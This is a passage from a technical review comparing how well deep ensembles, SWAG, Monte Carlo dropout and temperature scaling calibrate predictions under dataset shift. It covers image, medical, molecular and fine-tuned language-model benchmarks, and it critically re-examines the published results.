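| Single network | 0.708 | 0.140 | −0.140 | 1.514 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.710 | 0.138 | −0.138 | 1.461 |
| SWAG | 0.733 | 0.117 | −0.117 | 1.317 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.752 | 0.019 | −0.015 | 1.068 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.762 | 0.033 | −0.033 | 1.009 |
| **FMoW, worst region** | | | | |
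| Single network | 0.310 | 0.526 | −0.526 | 5.439 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.307 | 0.520 | −0.520 | 5.400 |
| SWAG | 0.308 | 0.501 | −0.500 | 4.913 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.342 | 0.271 | −0.271 | 3.446 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.338 | 0.270 | −0.270 | 3.243 |
| **RxRx1, new batches** | | | | |
| Single network | 0.083 | 0.262 | −0.262 | 7.197 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.083 | 0.288 | −0.288 | 7.503 |
| SWAG | 0.086 | 0.301 | −0.301 | 7.549 |
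| Deep ensemble | 0.122 | 0.071 | −0.061 | 5.677 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.126 | 0.085 | −0.078 | 5.824 |

The deep ensemble was more accurate than the single network, dropout and SWAG on all three tasks, and its ECE was 48% to 86% lower than the single network's. On iWildCam, the single network had a mean confidence of 0.848 and an accuracy of 70.8%, while the ensemble had a mean confidence of 0.767 and an accuracy of 75.2%. Ensembling therefore narrowed the gap by both lowering confidence and raising accuracy. Starting all members from one pretrained checkpoint did not prevent this benefit, although it did in the same study's tests on text.

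Over all FMoW regions together, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.353 for the single network. It was still badly calibrated in the worst region, where its mean confidence was 0.61 but it was right only 34% of the time. Both models were more overconfident in that region than their overall ECEs indicate.

On RxRx1, giving all 1,139 treatments the same probability would produce an NLL of 7.04. The single network, dropout and SWAG all predicted the right treatment nearly a hundred times as often as chance would, but their confident mistakes raised their NLL above 7.04.

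SWAG's ECE was about 0.02 lower than the single network's on iWildCam and FMoW, but 0.04 higher on RxRx1. Most of the small iWildCam gain was already present without shift, since SWAG's ECE was 0.017 lower at familiar camera sites (0.087 against 0.104) and 0.023 lower at new ones. Dropout barely changed calibration on iWildCam and FMoW, and worsened it on RxRx1.

The ensembles can't be compared in the same way because the appendix appears to contain a mistake. Its table for familiar cameras gives most ensembles nearly the same results as its table for new cameras. For example, the deep ensemble's accuracy is 0.752 in both. According to a figure caption, ensembles were less accurate than single models at familiar sites, but this claim is probably based on the repeated numbers. The only ensemble whose results differ between the two tables uses the Laplace approximation, and it was more accurate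 at familiar sites than the corresponding single model.

The printed confidence intervals also understate how much the ensembles vary. Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks per method and formed each five-member ensemble by leaving out a different one, so any two ensembles shared four members. The overlap matters little for a difference as large as 0.019 against 0.117, but it does matter when comparing different kinds of ensemble.

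### Why MultiSWAG was overconfident this time

MultiSWAG was underconfident on CIFAR-10 at every corruption level, but overconfident on all three WILDS tasks. It was more overconfident than the plain ensemble on iWildCam and RxRx1, and about as overconfident on FMoW. Seligmann and colleagues say this happened even though SWAG was better calibrated than the single network. Their figures support that claim about SWAG for iWildCam and FMoW, but not for RxRx1.

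The likely reason is that the Gaussians were too narrow, because fine-tuning uses small steps to preserve what the pretrained network has learned. On iWildCam the learning rate was only 0.00003, and SWAG followed the same schedule as the other methods. When the Gaussian is narrow, all the draws lie close to the mean, so SWAG behaves much like SWA. In the original SWAG paper, SWA sometimes raised the ECE, so a narrow Gaussian would also explain how SWAG could be more overconfident than the single network on RxRx1. A larger learning rate or a wider covariance might have helped, but the study did not test either.

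On FMoW and RxRx1, MultiSWAG also applied SWAG only to the last layer of each member, which limits what its draws can add to a plain ensemble. It still had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble on iWildCam and FMoW. On iWildCam its *macro F1*, a measure of accuracy that weights rare and common species equally, was 0.337, against 0.312 for the deep ensemble. A user who cares about rare animals might reasonably accept slightly more overconfidence for the higher macro F1.

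### Estimating wealth from satellite images

The fourth WILDS image task, PovertyMap, is a regression task. The network estimates an index of household wealth for an area in Africa from a satellite image. Its output is a normal distribution, so calibration here means that intervals contain the true value as often as they should. If $\rho_m$ is a confidence level, such as 0.9, and $p_{\text{obs}}(\rho_m)$ is the share of true values that fall inside the corresponding interval, the *quantile calibration error* (QCE) is

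$$\text{QCE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl|p_{\text{obs}}(\rho_m) - \rho_m\bigr|.$$

Seligmann and colleagues used ten levels. They measured accuracy by the correlation between estimated and true wealth, taking the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Method | Correlation, shifted | QCE, shifted | QCE, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.487 | 0.382 | 0.348 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.491 | 0.316 | 0.267 |
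| SWAG | 0.473 | 0.386 | 0.355 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.520 | 0.283 | 0.228 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.512 | 0.280 | 0.223 |

SWAG did not improve calibration on the shifted images. Its QCE was 0.386, compared with 0.382 for the single network and 0.283 for the ensemble. Dropout achieved about two thirds of the ensemble's reduction in QCE. The differences in correlation are too small to draw conclusions from, because each value has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08.

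The problem with SWAG was that its draws made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them could not change much. Two versions of the log-likelihood show this. The first averages the draws' probabilities separately for each image, so it improves when the draws disagree in useful ways. The second averages the probability each draw gives to the whole test set, which yields roughly the score of the best single draw. For the ensemble, the first version was −6.1 and the second −12.1, so its members disagreed a good deal. For SWAG, the two were −12.55 and −12.62.

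PovertyMap is a weaker test of dataset shift than it appears, because most of each method's calibration error was already present on the original data. This happened because the predicted distributions were too narrow. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the standard deviation at 0.1 for all methods, the value the single network had reached in training. But the single network's root mean squared error was 0.42 on the original test images and 0.52 on the shifted ones. If the errors are roughly normal, an interval meant to contain 90% of the true values would contain only about a quarter of them on the shifted images.

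Setting the standard deviation to 0.42, the typical error on the original data, could have removed most of this error by raising the same interval's coverage under shift to about 82%. This correction fits one number on validation data, as temperature scaling does for classifiers. The ensemble does have an advantage on PovertyMap, but the comparison is with an uncorrected network whose intervals were several times too narrow.

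### Eight natural shifts in a study from 2025

Roschewitz and colleagues tested temperature scaling and other corrections applied after training. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks. The shifts included new scanners for mammograms, a different patient population for chest X-rays, different staining for tissue slides, and a change from everyday photographs to other types of image. They left Bayesian methods out of scope and tested neither SWAG nor Monte Carlo dropout, so the study compares ensembles only with single networks and with corrections such as temperature scaling.

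Earlier studies had disagreed on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling improved calibration under shift whichever correction they applied, both for networks trained from random weights and for networks fine-tuned from *foundation models*, which are pretrained on very large, general image collections. The fine-tuned networks were much better calibrated than the others from the start, which the researchers attributed to pretraining after a separate test with models of different sizes. Combining fine-tuning with ensembling gave the best results.

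Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging was better under shift in all eight tasks, while fitting one after averaging was better on the original data in five. For example, suppose an ensemble of calibrated members has an accuracy of 0.85 and a mean confidence of 0.80 on the original data. If a shift lowers its accuracy by 0.15 and its confidence by 0.10, accuracy and confidence both end at 0.70. A temperature fitted after averaging would have raised the confidence to 0.85 on the original data, so the same shift would leave the ensemble with a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70.

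This result also helps to interpret the WILDS figures. The ensembles there combined uncorrected, overconfident members and were still overconfident under shift. Correcting each member first would presumably have reduced the ensembles' overconfidence, most of all on FMoW and RxRx1.

Changing the training loss can also improve calibration, without training several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues combined *label smoothing*, which replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme ones, with a term that rewards less certain predictions. Without any correction after training, this combination halved the ECE under shift on two of the tasks and gave the lowest ECE of the five training losses on seven of the eight tasks. Once they applied such a correction, no loss was consistently better than the ordinary one.

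### Referring uncertain retina scans to a doctor

In medicine, a model's confidence is often used to decide which cases a doctor should see. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested this use on photographs of the retina. The networks had to detect sight-threatening *diabetic retinopathy*, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. They were trained on 35,126 images from the United States. The shifted test set contained 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment and from a different patient population.

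Band and colleagues ranked the test images by the model's uncertainty, assumed that a doctor would examine the most uncertain ones, and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, this accuracy should rise as the doctor takes over more cases. They tested ensembles with three members and dropout with only five masks, but did not test SWAG.

| Method | US images, none referred | US images, half referred | Indian images, none referred | Indian images, half referred | Indian images, 70% referred |
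|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |

On the American images, referring half the cases cut the single network's error rate from 11.4% to 4.1%. On the Indian images it fell only from 13.8% to 12.4%, so picking cases by the network's uncertainty was hardly better than picking them at random. The deep ensemble's error rate fell from 12.5% to 7.6%. But it rose to 9.9% when 70% of the cases went to the doctor, so mistakes were more common among the predictions the ensemble was most certain of.

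Dropout was slightly better than the deep ensemble on the American images but lost most of its benefit on the Indian ones, even when combined with ensembling. The best method on the Indian images after referral was an ensemble of networks trained by variational inference, with 93.7% accuracy when half the cases were referred and 94.0% when 70% were. Single networks trained this way had been the second least accurate on the American images, so the American results would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for the Indian ones.

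The referral test mainly measures the order of the confidences, not their level. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling changes every confidence but never their order, so it would leave the single network's row in the table unchanged. Calibration errors do not show this practical limit of temperature scaling. The usual medical measure, the AUROC for separating sick from healthy patients, did not show the problem either. For the single network, it was higher on the Indian images (92.2%) than on the American ones (87.4%).

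In a second test, the networks learned only from cases that were at most moderate and then classified 3,524 severe ones. They performed well, probably because severe cases show stronger versions of the same signs. Dropout reached 100% accuracy on the remaining images once about half had been referred to a doctor, while the single network reached it only at a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. A natural shift does not necessarily make a task harder, and a method that fails under one shift may work under another on the same kind of image.

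### Molecules with new scaffolds

*MUBen* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2023) allows a direct comparison of all four methods on predicting molecular properties such as toxicity. It uses four kinds of network. Three were pretrained, on text formulas, molecular graphs or three-dimensional structures, and the fourth used 200 hand-made features. To create a natural shift, the benchmark divides each dataset by *scaffold*, the core framework of a molecule, so that the test molecules have different scaffolds from the training molecules. Dividing the data at random instead gave an ECE about 35% lower on average.

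The following table averages the published results over the four networks. Tox21 and ToxCast contain toxicity measurements. The last column is the average rank by ECE over all eight classification datasets, where 1 is the best of 32 combinations of network and method.

| Method | Tox21, ECE | Tox21, NLL | ToxCast, ECE | ToxCast, NLL | Rank by ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.111 | 0.421 | 15.4 |
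| Temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.260 | 0.127 | 0.472 | 12.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.040 | 0.263 | 0.106 | 0.411 | 13.5 |
| SWAG | 0.050 | 0.282 | 0.113 | 0.422 | 17.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.036 | 0.253 | 0.098 | 0.398 | 9.3 |

The ensemble had the best average rank and the lowest NLL on both datasets. SWAG ranked below the uncorrected single network, and on Tox21 its ECE and NLL were higher for all four kinds of network. Li and colleagues suggest that SWAG's additional training steps made the networks overfit. They also warn that they searched only a coarse grid of settings, so better tuning might have improved SWAG's results.

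Temperature scaling came second in the ranking, which is better than its results on corrupted images would suggest. One reason may be that the validation molecules also had new scaffolds, so the temperature was fitted to data on which the network already showed some of its overconfidence under shift. But on ToxCast, scaling raised the NLL for all four kinds of network and the ECE for two of them. Li and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between validation and test molecules.

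The ensemble's advantage was less consistent in regression. On a dataset of lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), the ensemble had a higher calibration error than the single network for two of the four kinds of network, and SWAG had a higher error for all four. New scaffolds were not the main source of miscalibration in the regression tasks. On QM9, a set of quantum-mechanical properties, prediction errors grew steadily as the test molecules became less similar to the training scaffolds, but calibration error stayed about the same. Averaged over all the regression datasets, calibration error was 19% higher on random splits, where the networks predicted narrower distributions, than on scaffold splits.

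## Fine-tuned language models

Deep ensembles lost most of their advantage when Seligmann and colleagues moved from images to text. On two tasks with a fine-tuned language model, the ensemble was hardly better than a single member. In later tests on larger models, some ensembles helped a good deal and others not at all. The outcome seems to depend on how far fine-tuning moves the members from their shared starting weights.

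### A shared starting point

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble start from different random weights. Pretraining a language model several times takes too much computation for most users, so they fine-tune one pretrained model repeatedly. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three remaining sources of variety for BERT, an early pretrained language model: the random weights of the new output layer, the order of the training data, and the dropout masks used in training. The members still tend to stay close to the pretrained weights they share, so ensembling them usually helps only marginally.

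To check whether two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ lie in the same basin, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between them:

$$\theta(\mu) = (1-\mu)\,\theta_1 + \mu\,\theta_2, \quad 0 \le \mu \le 1.$$

If the loss stays low along the whole path between two networks' weights, the networks probably share a basin. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) found such low-loss paths between language models with a common pretraining history. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from the same weights can end in a small set of basins instead of one. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), fine-tuning with a large learning rate created a high-loss barrier between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, while smaller rates did not.

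Sharing a basin does not make an ensemble useless, since SWAG draws all its networks from one basin and often improves the probabilities. The members also have to be far enough apart to disagree. Suppose two members have weights $\bar\theta + \delta$ and $\bar\theta - \delta$. For small δ, their average prediction is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[p(y \mid x, \bar\theta+\delta) + p(y \mid x, \bar\theta-\delta)\bigr] = p(y \mid x, \bar\theta) + O(\|\delta\|^2),$$

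which is almost the prediction of a single network with weights $\bar\theta$. Halving the distance between the members cuts the effect of averaging to about a quarter.

### Toxic comments and product reviews

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on two WILDS text tasks. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The main score is its accuracy on the group of comments where it does worst, and the groups depend on the demographic identities mentioned in the comments. In Amazon, the model predicts a product review's star rating, from one to five, and the test reviewers wrote none of the training reviews. The ensembles had four members on CivilComments and five on Amazon.

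| Task and method | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CivilComments, worst group** | | | | |
| Single network | 0.420 | 0.353 | −0.353 | 1.455 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.326 | 0.417 | −0.417 | 1.391 |
| SWAG | 0.448 | 0.197 | −0.184 | 0.872 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.419 | 0.349 | −0.349 | 1.416 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.429 | 0.183 | −0.183 | 0.819 |
| **CivilComments, average over groups** | | | | |
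| Single network | 0.916 | 0.012 | −0.012 | 0.207 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.918 | 0.007 | +0.006 | 0.204 |
| SWAG | 0.877 | 0.152 | +0.152 | 0.396 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.916 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.204 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.901 | 0.184 | +0.184 | 0.388 |
| **Amazon, new reviewers** | | | | |
| Single network | 0.655 | 0.067 | −0.067 | 0.815 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.657 | 0.020 | −0.019 | 0.789 |
| SWAG | 0.639 | 0.032 | +0.031 | 0.840 |
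| Deep ensemble | 0.659 | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.800 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.646 | 0.040 | +0.040 | 0.828 |

The ensemble lowered the single network's ECE by only 13% on Amazon and barely changed it on CivilComments, compared with reductions of 48% to 86% on the WILDS image tasks.

SWAG was the least confident of the single-model methods on both tasks. That helped in the worst CivilComments group, where every other single model was far too confident, but it made SWAG underconfident on Amazon. Averaged over the CivilComments groups, SWAG had an ECE of 0.152, against 0.012 for the single network. On Amazon, dropout had a lower ECE and NLL than SWAG. Seligmann and colleagues write in their abstract that methods such as SWAG "achieve the best calibration" on language models, but their tables support this only for the worst CivilComments group.

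The worst-group figures also need careful interpretation. An accuracy of 42% on a binary task, compared with 92% on average, suggests that the group consists mostly of toxic comments, which the models tend to miss. Selecting comments by their true label can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 100 comments a 20% chance of being toxic, and 20 of them are. It calls all 100 harmless with 80% confidence and is right about 80 of them. On the 20 toxic comments, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. SWAG may therefore score better in this group only because it is less confident everywhere. Its NLL of 0.872 was still worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting a probability of 0.5.

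On Amazon, the move to new reviewers hardly changed the differences between the methods. The shift lowered the signed error by 0.018 for the single network and the ensemble, 0.017 for dropout and 0.016 for SWAG. Dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble under shift because it was already better calibrated on familiar reviewers (an ECE of 0.015 against 0.040). SWAG was underconfident by 0.047 before the shift, so the shift slightly improved its calibration.

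Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because all members started close together and converged to the same solution. But ensembles worked well on the iWildCam image task, where the members also shared a pretrained start, so a shared start alone cannot explain the failure. Too few training steps are an unlikely cause, since training took 84,000 steps on CivilComments and 97,000 on iWildCam. The learning rate on the text tasks was a third of the one on iWildCam, which may have kept the members closer together.

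They also caution that both text tasks use DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that architecture. One of their results suggests that ensembling can still help with DistilBERT. On Amazon, an ensemble of models with variational inference in the last layer had an ECE of 0.105 and an NLL of 0.748, compared with 0.154 and 0.898 for a single such model. These models were more accurate but more overconfident than the ordinary network, so the ensemble had more overconfidence to correct.

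### Low-rank adapters

Newer studies mostly fine-tune language models through *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a pretrained matrix $W^*$ with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

$$W = W^* + \alpha BA,$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small, often 8. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but its adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

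Adapters greatly reduce the storage that ensembles need. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that LLaMA-13b takes 25 GB on disk and one adapter takes 30 MB. Five fully fine-tuned copies would need 125 GB, while one base model with five adapters needs little more than 25 GB. Adapters also make SWAG practical, because each of its 22 stored vectors need only be as large as the adapter. Each ensemble member or SWAG draw still needs its own pass through the whole model.

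### Ensembles of adapters

Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of five adapters for LLaMA-13b on six multiple-choice datasets. The ensembles usually had higher accuracy and lower ECE than their members, often by a considerable margin, whereas Monte Carlo dropout improved only marginally on a single model. Ensembles also improved NLL and ECE under shift, for example when models trained on everyday-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA answered MMLU exam questions, which cover many school and university subjects. Wang and colleagues report these shift results only as plots.

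Their experiments with regularisation, which restrains training to prevent overfitting, support the idea that the ensemble members must move apart. Stopping training early, or penalising predictions that differed from the pretrained model's, could remove the benefit of ensembling, and both methods keep the members close to their common starting point. Either random adapter weights or a different order of the training data was enough to make an ensemble work, and the order of the data contributed more.

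Ensembling did not fix severe overfitting. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, after 20 epochs of training on 411 questions, the ensemble had an accuracy of 41%, an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04. This NLL is worse than the 1.39 that would result from giving each of the four answers a probability of 0.25. Very strong weight decay, which pulls the entries of B towards zero, prevented the rise in NLL, and combining it with ensembling gave the best NLL.

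### SWAG with adapters

The most direct comparison of SWAG, dropout and ensembles on a large language model comes from Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with rank-8 adapters and fitted SWAG's Gaussian only to the adapter weights. Ensembles had five members, while SWAG averaged over 15 weight draws and dropout over 15 masks. The tasks were CommonsenseQA and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and ARC. Each table cell gives the NLL followed by the ECE, averaged over three training runs.

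| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.68 / 0.091 | 0.69 / 0.064 | 0.68 / 0.083 | 1.14 / 0.303 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.68 / 0.087 | 0.69 / 0.066 | 0.68 / 0.075 | 1.20 / 0.078 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.68 / 0.090 | 0.65 / 0.045 | 0.67 / 0.066 | 1.08 / 0.053 |
| SWA | 1.00 / 0.149 | 0.89 / 0.142 | 1.06 / 0.142 | 1.87 / 0.279 |
| SWAG | 0.60 / 0.048 | 0.79 / 0.110 | 0.62 / 0.065 | 1.12 / 0.109 |
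| MultiSWAG | 0.49 / 0.047 | 0.59 / 0.047 | 0.53 / 0.064 | 0.91 / 0.049 |

MultiSWAG had the lowest NLL on all four tasks. A single SWAG model had a lower NLL than the LoRA ensemble on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy but a higher one on the other two. The single network's ECE of 0.303 on ARC-Challenge has a standard error of 0.194, so it is weak evidence of that method's calibration.

SWA made the probabilities much worse here, although it improved them in most of the original image experiments. On OpenBookQA, it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.2% but also raised the NLL from 0.68 to 1.00. Sampling weights from SWAG's Gaussian reversed most of this increase by correcting overconfidence that the averaged weights had introduced.

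For the test under shift, models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA answered questions from ARC and from the law and computer science parts of MMLU.

| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU law | MMLU computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.96 / 0.049 | 1.15 / 0.109 | 1.40 / 0.152 | 1.29 / 0.114 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 / 0.050 | 1.15 / 0.108 | 1.40 / 0.151 | 1.29 / 0.116 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.96 / 0.049 | 1.15 / 0.115 | 1.40 / 0.158 | 1.29 / 0.124 |
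| SWA | 1.43 / 0.196 | 1.84 / 0.278 | 2.39 / 0.331 | 2.56 / 0.353 |
| SWAG | 1.02 / 0.074 | 1.28 / 0.155 | 1.64 / 0.201 | 1.60 / 0.207 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.86 / 0.038 | 1.05 / 0.082 | 1.42 / 0.139 | 1.37 / 0.154 |

A single SWAG model had higher NLL and ECE than the uncorrected network on all four shifted sets, the reverse of the result on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. SWAG's accuracy was more robust to shift, as Onal and colleagues say of their approach, but its calibration was not. MultiSWAG did better than the single network on ARC but had no clear advantage on MMLU. On the law questions, every method had a higher NLL than uniform guessing (1.39).

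Dropout and the LoRA ensemble matched the single network's NLL to two decimal places on every shifted set. Dropout probably had little effect because its masks remove inputs only to the adapters, whose corrections may be small. The ensemble's members must have agreed on nearly every answer. Onal and colleagues call this result surprising, given the gains that Wang and colleagues reported.

Ensembling did improve calibration in this setting when the members were SWA models. Under shift, averaging five SWA models lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.080 on OpenBookQA and from 0.196 to 0.102 on ARC-Easy, and accuracy also rose. These models had the same pretrained start as the ordinary ones, but SWA kept their learning rate high. They had probably moved further from the start and from each other, and they were also more overconfident, so averaging had more to correct.

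Tuning the scale of the Gaussian might have improved the single SWAG model. Onal and colleagues sampled at the original scale, though they note that users can adjust it. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), a privacy study that uses SWAG with LoRA, reports better calibration after tuning the scale. A fitted temperature could also have lowered SWA's confidence with one pass per question. Neither Onal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of MultiSWAG's benefit it would match.

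### Larger models and newer tests

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that deep ensembles were often the best method for accuracy, ECE and NLL together on Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in these comparisons. Even ordinary fine-tuning left this model much better calibrated than smaller ones, though dropout's ECE still varied from 0.012 to 0.122 across six datasets. The test questions in the 32B experiment all came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results do not show how the methods rank under shift. The largest model on which SWAG has been fully compared with both ensembles and dropout appears to be LLaMA-2-7B, in a 2024 comparison.

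Studies of smaller models do not settle the ranking. A method proposed in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) matched or beat ensembles on NLL with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compared SWAG with deep ensembles on three datasets, including the sentiment dataset SST-2, and found that ensembles did better on the main measures of prediction. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that a single network with LoRA was better calibrated in most experiments than an ensemble of 16 networks without it. The paper suggests that having fewer trainable weights may help, and found that too high a LoRA rank can worsen calibration.

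*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) repeated the shift from OpenBookQA to ARC and MMLU, but its dropout results differ sharply from those of Onal and colleagues (2024). On OpenBookQA, both dropout models had an accuracy of 77.7%, with ECEs of 0.087 and 0.088. On ARC-Easy, the ECE was 0.050 in the 2024 study and 0.155 in the 2026 one, although the 2026 model was much more accurate (77.2% against 60.1%). On law questions, the ECEs were 0.151 and 0.342. The two studies may have used different law questions, but the gap on ARC-Easy shows that similar calibration on the original task does not guarantee similar calibration under shift.

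The shift in these studies is real in that nobody artificially altered the questions. But moving from one set of exam questions to another is a narrower test than moving to new reviewers on a shopping site, and it provides little evidence about how users' requests change over time. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) still follows this pattern, training Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and testing it on ARC, chemistry and physics. One adapter method in its comparison, C-LoRA, had an ECE of 0.065 on OpenBookQA and 0.303 on physics.

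### Multiple-choice answers and free text

The adapter results above come from tasks with a fixed list of answers, which makes confidence easy to define. Wang and colleagues, for example, take the probabilities the model gives the answer letters and rescale them to sum to 1. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.20 in total and all other words 0.50, its confidence in "a" becomes 0.60. ECE and NLL can then be calculated the same way as for image classifiers.

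A free-text answer has no such list. The model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities measures a model's confidence in one particular wording. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.2, so its confidence that the answer is Paris is at least 0.9. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens.

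*Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) lists several uncertainty measures designed for language models. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question. Other methods have the model judge its own answer or train it to predict its uncertainty. SWAG, dropout and ensembles could supply the repeated answers, but a good ECE on multiple-choice questions does not show that they would make free-text confidence reliable. Wang and colleagues say that LoRA ensembles also apply to open-ended generation, but they tested only single-token answers.

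## Recognising inputs from outside the training classes

Deep ensembles were usually the best of the four methods at flagging inputs that belong to none of the training classes, although there is less evidence on this than on calibration. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout sometimes did better than a single network and sometimes worse. Temperature scaling can make a network much less confident on unfamiliar inputs without making them easier to distinguish from familiar ones.

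### Low confidence as an alarm

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's confidence is below a threshold, or when the entropy of the predicted probabilities is above a threshold. A user can choose the threshold on validation data from the training classes, for example so that the detector flags 5% of those inputs. The share of unfamiliar inputs it catches then depends on how much lower the model's confidence is on them than on familiar inputs.

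Good calibration on the training classes does not guarantee that a classifier will be less confident on inputs from outside them. Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of inputs from the training classes. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 0.5, because it gives them the same confidence as familiar ones. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that the usual training losses control a network's probabilities only on data like the training data. On other inputs, the probabilities can take any value unless the training set includes OOD examples.

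High entropy can also mean that an input is familiar but ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Averaging several networks makes it possible to separate the two cases. If H is the entropy and $p_m$ the probabilities from network m, then

$$H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Bigr) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}.$$

If two networks both give an image class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and their disagreement is zero. If one network gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, the entropy is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement. A single network has no disagreement, with or without temperature scaling. Most published comparisons of the four methods nevertheless use the total entropy or the confidence.

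### Five known classes and five unknown ones

Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. This is a hard version of the task because some of the unknown classes, such as trucks, resemble known ones, such as automobiles.

They made one histogram of the entropies for the known classes and another for the unknown ones, and measured how much the two differed. If $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of known and unknown images in bin b, their score is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence:

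$$\sum_b (p_b - q_b)\log\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

It is zero when the histograms are identical and grows as they separate.

| Method | Separation score |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Single network | 3.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.04 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG with only the diagonal covariance | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

Maddox and colleagues write that SWAG and dropout did best, but their table puts the single network ahead of dropout. They also describe the histograms as more distinct for both versions of SWAG than for the other methods, particularly temperature scaling, but the diagonal version scored well below temperature scaling. The table's column is headed "JS-Distance", but a Jensen–Shannon distance cannot exceed 1, so the values must be the divergence above.

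The top four scores are too close together to rank the methods. Each is a single value with no measure of spread, and the score is very sensitive to nearly empty bins. Maddox and colleagues smoothed the bins with a constant of 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero. If a bin holds 100 of the 5,000 known images and no unknown ones, it adds about 0.24 to the score. A single unknown image in that bin would cut that to 0.09. That 0.15 drop is larger than the gap between the single network and dropout, and almost as large as SWAG's lead over the single network.

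A high score does not guarantee that an entropy threshold will detect unknown images well either, because the score does not depend on the order of the bins. If half the known images had very low entropy, the other half had very high entropy, and all the unknown images fell in between, the score would be very high, but the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

The clearest result is that SWA scored little more than half as high as the single network. Sampling from SWAG's Gaussian raised the score above the single network's. The test did not include a deep ensemble.

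### The same test on other data

Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, used the same design and score with three architectures and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They randomly split each dataset's classes into five known and five unknown.

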